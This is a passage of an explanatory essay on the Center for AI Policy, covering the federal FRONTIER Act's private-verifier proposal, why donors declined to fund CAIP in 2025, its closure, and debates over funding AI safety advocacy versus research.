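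But CAIP's favoured bills might not have passed in a busier session either. CAIP's newsletter also listed AI measures that did become law, including programmes in the annual defence acts and, in 2025, the Take It Down Act against intimate images published without consent. Congress could act on AI when a problem was concrete enough or a provision fitted into a bill that had to pass, but it had not yet shown any willingness to make developers prove their systems were safe.

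CAIP's other answer, that it was preparing for a crisis, is harder to test. Before a crisis, an effective group and an ineffective one may both have passed no laws. The best available signs of effectiveness are repeat meetings with senior staff and requests for advice. Green-Lowe reported both, but he is the only source for either. The plan also needed steady funding because, although a draft bill can stay online for years, staff change jobs and forget people who stop visiting. A year of support, such as the $288,000 recommended for CAIP in 2024, would therefore lose much of its value if nobody funded the next year.

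### Where similar proposals stand in late 2026

The federal proposal closest to CAIP's audits is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would require very large developers to hire licensed private verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order. In late August, PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* still listed the bill's status as introduced. An earlier draft from June was milder than CAIP's permits because it did not require government approval before deployment, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. The Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models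 on unspecified criteria, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The executive branch could evidently restrain AI companies without Congress, but a later President could drop the practice, as Green-Lowe had warned could happen with executive orders.

No known source traces the FRONTIER Act to CAIP, and others also advocated private verifiers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed government-authorised certifiers in the same month as CAIP's second edition. Ball's scheme was voluntary and offered developers protection from some lawsuits in return for taking part. CAIP had endorsed an earlier Obernolte bill, so his office may well have known CAIP's work. CAIP was also happy for offices to use its ideas without credit, so the lack of acknowledgement doesn't rule out some influence.

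## Why donors declined in 2025, and the dispute over it

In 2024, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) could raise money more easily than it could hire staff. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting a new employee took about 80 hours, while raising the money for a year of that person's pay took about one hour. He hired people as quickly as he could find good candidates, and by January 2025 CAIP had ten staff. Then its funding fell by more than half. Green-Lowe wrote that the team had looked modest given what donors were offering in 2024, and that the donors' later refusals surprised him.

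### How CAIP ran out of money

By May 2025, CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 in cash, enough for about five weeks. Another grant the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grant would have added only about two months.

Salaries and health insurance took up more than 90 per cent of the budget, so CAIP could save money only by cutting staff. Green-Lowe thought that would defeat the purpose. Two lobbyists already had to cover all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Congressional offices had also asked CAIP awkward questions when it had nobody to organise public support. Even with half the staff, $150,000 would by then have lasted only a little over two months.

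Green-Lowe named eight donors he had approached without success:

- Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, since renamed Coefficient Giving
- Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors
- Macroscopic Ventures
- the Long-Term Future Fund
- the crowdfunding site Manifund
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
- the blogger Scott Alexander
- JueYan Zhang, an individual donor

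He still hoped for money from five places, and reported a problem with each.

| Possible source | Problem | Earliest news or money |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Very competitive | Decision in June |
| SFF | New limits on grants to 501(c)(4) groups | Payment in September or October |
| Siegel Foundation | Had not yet agreed to accept an application | Payment near the end of 2025 |
| Private donor | Tax agency had not approved the partner charity that would receive the gift | No date |
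| Manifund campaign on chemical and biological risks | Dozens of competing projects | No date |

Even if all five had paid about as much as he could reasonably hope, CAIP would barely have covered its costs for 2025 and would have started 2026 with nothing.

Manifund is on both lists, possibly because its "refusal" was an earlier crowdfunding campaign that fell short. In reply to Green-Lowe's appeal, someone from Manifund said they had not spoken with CAIP before and would be happy to help it receive grants. CAIP's Manifund page lists a campaign for its general advocacy as well as the one on chemical and biological risks. In an undated update, CAIP said the general campaign was $20,000 below its minimum with 11 days left.

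The public appeal brought in some money, including $10,000 from one reader. Another reader was unwilling to give alone, because a donation would be worth much more if CAIP survived, and wanted a pact in which nobody paid unless pledges reached a target. This was a version of the "donor-chicken" that Lightspeed's founders had complained about two years earlier.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) announced in June that it was closing. In its final newsletter, CAIP listed what staff had finished in their "last normal week", including an estimate of what its model bill would cost the government and companies. It said that some small projects might continue and that new donations could still revive the organization. Jakub Kraus hoped to keep writing a similar newsletter on his own. Green-Lowe continued a series of essays about how donors had underfunded advocacy, and another employee compiled internal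 documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor.

### The limits at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Green-Lowe's report that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) would limit its funding for 501(c)(4) groups is hard to confirm. SFF mentions no such limit in its 2025 results. It again supported the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and recommended $516,000 for the advocacy group Encode, both of which are 501(c)(4)s. SFF may still have capped its total funding for such groups, or the amount each could receive, without saying so.

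The Survival and Flourishing Fund's later rules make a limit more plausible. For 2026, the fund requires nonprofit applicants to have charity status or a sponsor that has it. Read literally, this rule would have required CAIP to apply through a charity.

Timing was a more certain problem. CAIP needed about $532,000 to last from the start of June to the end of September. SFF's Speculation Grants are faster, and in the 2025 round the Secure AI Project, which advocates state laws on AI safety, received one of $520,000. An advance of that size would have covered almost all of what CAIP needed, but it is not known whether CAIP asked for one.

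### What donors may have had against CAIP

None of the eight donors seems to have explained its decision in public, so most of what is known about their reasons comes from Green-Lowe. Some told him other groups looked more promising, some no longer thought politics was an effective route to AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money. He said none of them gave a specific criticism of CAIP's work. In a reply to a commenter, he added that at least one major donor had asked how much good CAIP's favoured laws would do and how close they had come to passing.

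Donors had good reasons to give such vague answers. A donor doesn't have to find anything wrong with CAIP to prefer another group. If a congressional aide or a rival advocate had criticised CAIP in confidence, repeating the criticism could have exposed that person and hurt CAIP further. One commenter on the appeal argued that small donors should therefore be wary of a group that every large donor had turned down, because the large donors probably knew something. He doubted that they had refused only because funding political advocacy was politically difficult for them, since he would then have expected them to recommend CAIP privately to donors with fewer constraints.

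Mowshowitz (2025) similarly argues in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that the obvious opportunities in charity probably already have funding, so a well-known group that still needs money may have a hidden flaw. This worry goes away if a donor knows why others didn't give. He also warned against leaving too many decisions to large institutions, which seems relevant because some of CAIP's donors relied on what third parties told them. If several of them asked the same person, their refusals are much weaker evidence than if each had investigated separately.

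Donors may also have noticed that Thomas Larsen, CAIP's first head, left in spring 2024, less than a year after it started. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, considered CAIP too weak to succeed in the short time he thought remained before superintelligence, and preferred research and forecasting to CAIP's daily work. Green-Lowe accepted that this counted against CAIP and agreed that it would probably fail, but he thought the stakes made a small chance of success worth funding.

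He later endorsed a commenter's theory that donors had given Larsen's departure far too much weight. The dates don't fit this theory very well, because Larsen left before the 2024 SFF round, which went well for CAIP. After that round, Zvi Mowshowitz listed Green-Lowe as CAIP's leader in *The Big Nonprofits Post* and still gave CAIP his highest confidence rating. Larsen's departure can explain the sudden loss of support in 2025 only if donors heard his reasons for leaving late or took a long time to act on them.

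A September 2025 post-mortem by a former employee is more damaging to CAIP. The employee wrote that several people who knew the funding world blamed CAIP's own shortcomings more than any general dislike of advocacy. Its biggest mistake was probably hiring too quickly. Some people had jobs that didn't suit them, the team lacked important skills such as technical expertise, and a reorganisation fixed only part of the problem. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue CAIP's mission, which contributed to two founding members leaving early.

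The former employee still wanted donors to fund advocacy and had no obvious reason to exaggerate CAIP's failings. The employee's account also fits Green-Lowe's description of a year in which he hired as fast as he could. But Green-Lowe complained that some donors had "ghosted" CAIP, while the former employee knew of none that had dismissed it without at least a shallow evaluation. Nobody the employee consulted thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

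### How to value a law that probably won't pass

Green-Lowe couldn't see why the donor's test of how close a law came to passing should count against CAIP, because the laws CAIP favoured were less likely to pass than those other groups favoured but would do much more good if they did. Both sides could agree on the facts and still rank CAIP differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a modest bill would do one point of good and a strong one 100.

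| | Modest bill | Strong bill |
|---|---|---|
| Good done if it becomes law | 1 | 100 |
| Chance of passing without lobbying | 50% | 0.1% |
| Chance after a year of lobbying | 55% | 0.2% |
| Good × chance without lobbying | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Good × increase in chance | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The value of a donation depends on how good the bill is and how much the money raises its chance of passing. By that measure, the strong bill is twice as good as the modest one. A donor who instead multiplies each bill's value by how close it is to passing will rate the modest bill five times as highly as the strong one, even though the modest bill might well have passed without anyone's help. If the donor judged CAIP by closeness to passing alone, Green-Lowe had a fair complaint.

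The strong bill's advantage depends on how much lobbying raises its chance of passing, which nobody can measure. If a year of lobbying raised that chance only from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, the modest bill would be the better one to fund. Closeness to passing may be a crude measure, but donors can at least observe it by checking whether a bill has sponsors or has cleared a committee.

Lobbying can also backfire. In the example, a 0.1 per cent chance of doing 100 points of harm would cancel the strong bill's whole gain. Advocates might turn AI safety into a partisan cause, or get Congress to pass a badly designed law that it then never repeals. CAIP tried to limit the first risk by working with both parties. The former employee suggested limiting the second by giving laws an expiry date, and pointed out that AI was becoming a political issue whether or not safety advocates took part.

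### Research and advocacy

Green-Lowe and the former employee also thought that donors were biased towards research. They argued that ideas about governing AI don't reach Congress by themselves. Green-Lowe estimated that the average congressional aide could spare only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. He counted about three researchers for every advocate in AI governance, while the former employee thought the ratio was closer to five to one.

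The post-mortem estimated that direct advocacy received less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding. Its author looked through publicly listed grants without doing a full calculation and got a figure below 2 per cent. The true share was probably higher, because some donors don't publish their political grants and individuals seldom publish theirs. The author was 90 per cent confident that it was between 1 and 15 per cent. Someone who knew the field suggested 2.5 per cent as a best guess, which would be $20 million of the perhaps $800 million spent on AI safety each year.

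The $20 million estimate for direct advocacy is very rough. The post-mortem's range for total spending was $400 million to $2 billion, so the figure could be as low as $4 million (1 per cent of $400 million) or as high as $300 million (15 per cent of $2 billion). If $20 million is about right, CAIP wanted 8 per cent of all the money for direct advocacy. That's a lot for one group with ten people, and a donor could think the field needed more advocates while doubting that so much should go to CAIP.

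A small share doesn't prove bias either. Failed advocacy can make later attempts harder, whereas failed research usually only wastes money. Charities can spend only a limited amount on lobbying, and experienced advocates who understand AI are scarce. Green-Lowe tried to show bias more directly by looking up the backgrounds of grantmaking staff at five large funders, including SFF, mostly on LinkedIn. He counted four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. His count doesn't show that these staff judged any particular application badly, though people may well favour the kind of work they know.

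The donors' other grants suggest that they turned CAIP down for different reasons. The Long-Term Future Fund did not seem to have supported any 501(c)(4), so its refusal is weak evidence about CAIP in particular. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for more moderate bills, so it did not object to all advocacy. A reply to a later Effective Altruism Forum post, *stop donating to ai safety research*, lists several AI policy grants of more than $1 million that Open Philanthropy made in 2025 under its new name, including one to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks.

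### Was CAIP the right group?

The best outside evidence in CAIP's favour is that people who compared it with many other applicants had rated it highly only a few months earlier. In late 2024, Mowshowitz called its model bill very thoughtful and said it was important to have one ready because Congress might act in a hurry after a catastrophe. He also thought the group could use more money. But he was judging mainly the bill, which he had reviewed in detail, so a donor worried about CAIP's management could agree with him and still decline to fund it.

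Some evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round remained keen on advocacy after CAIP closed, which makes it harder to argue that AI safety donors as a whole had given up on politics. According to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), an extra $15 million would have meant another $840,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $220,000 for the Secure AI Project. At least two of the round's evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, came from MIRI, which had turned CAIP down.

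Some donors also worried that advocacy groups compete for the same meetings, so a mediocre group might take time from a better one. The former employee doubted this and cited Representative Bill Foster, who visited CAIP's exhibits of AI risks and later attended other AI safety events. One congressman isn't much evidence, and he may have been interested already. But the number of available meetings probably isn't fixed when many aides have never heard the argument.

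The former employee argued more convincingly that CAIP left a gap, since they knew of no other advocacy group still developing detailed legislation for strong federal rules. Several people they spoke to were excited about a "CAIP 2.0", which suggests that at least some doubts were about this team and how it was run.

### Press attention and AI investments

Commenters on the appeal suggested two motives that donors would have been less likely to admit. One commenter, who worked in government relations, said that press coverage, including in Politico, had tied AI safety advocates to their wealthy backers and made it riskier for prominent people to fund federal policy work, but didn't know whether this had affected CAIP's donors. Green-Lowe had claimed in the same appeal that coverage was getting friendlier and that journalists were now focusing on the movement's proposals instead of its funding.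 If he was right, donors' fear of the press should have been fading by 2025, though they may have remembered the earlier articles.

Another commenter suspected that donors with investments in AI companies, or close ties to such investors, would avoid groups that might slow those companies down, but wasn't confident that this explained CAIP's troubles. Others mentioned Open Philanthropy's connections to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. The person who raised these connections thought both men were sincere and suspected a subtler bias, in which people who trust AI companies hire and fund others who trust them too.

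There is no direct evidence for this, and some of the refusals don't fit it. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt AI progress, so it can hardly have turned CAIP down to protect AI companies. It also depends on donations and may have had no money to spare.

Jaan Tallinn is also a counterexample, since he was an early investor in Anthropic and still funded CAIP. But his case is limited evidence about other donors. According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn set up SFF largely to have others make his donation decisions, so that people would stop trying to raise money from him whenever they talked. The evaluators who favoured CAIP in 2024 were not deciding what to do about their own shares in Anthropic. Tallinn still deserves credit for a system that could send his money to a group seeking to restrain a company he partly owned.

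### The money that came later

AI safety politics attracted far more money within a year of CAIP's closure. Public First Action, like CAIP, is a 501(c)(4) that wants stronger oversight of AI. By June 2026, it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. That total would have covered CAIP's minimum budget for 50 years.

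This shows that large-scale fundraising was possible with this cause and tax status. But Public First Action is linked to three political action committees, which spend money on elections, and its organisers attributed the surge in donations to a backlash against the AI industry's campaign spending. Donors who want to defend a friendly candidate in an election year may not want to pay lobbyists to promote a bill without a sponsor. These figures also give no indication that any of the eight donors changed its mind about CAIP.

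Axios reports that $20 million of the money, nearly a quarter, came from Anthropic. That share could not have gone to CAIP, which did not accept donations from AI companies.
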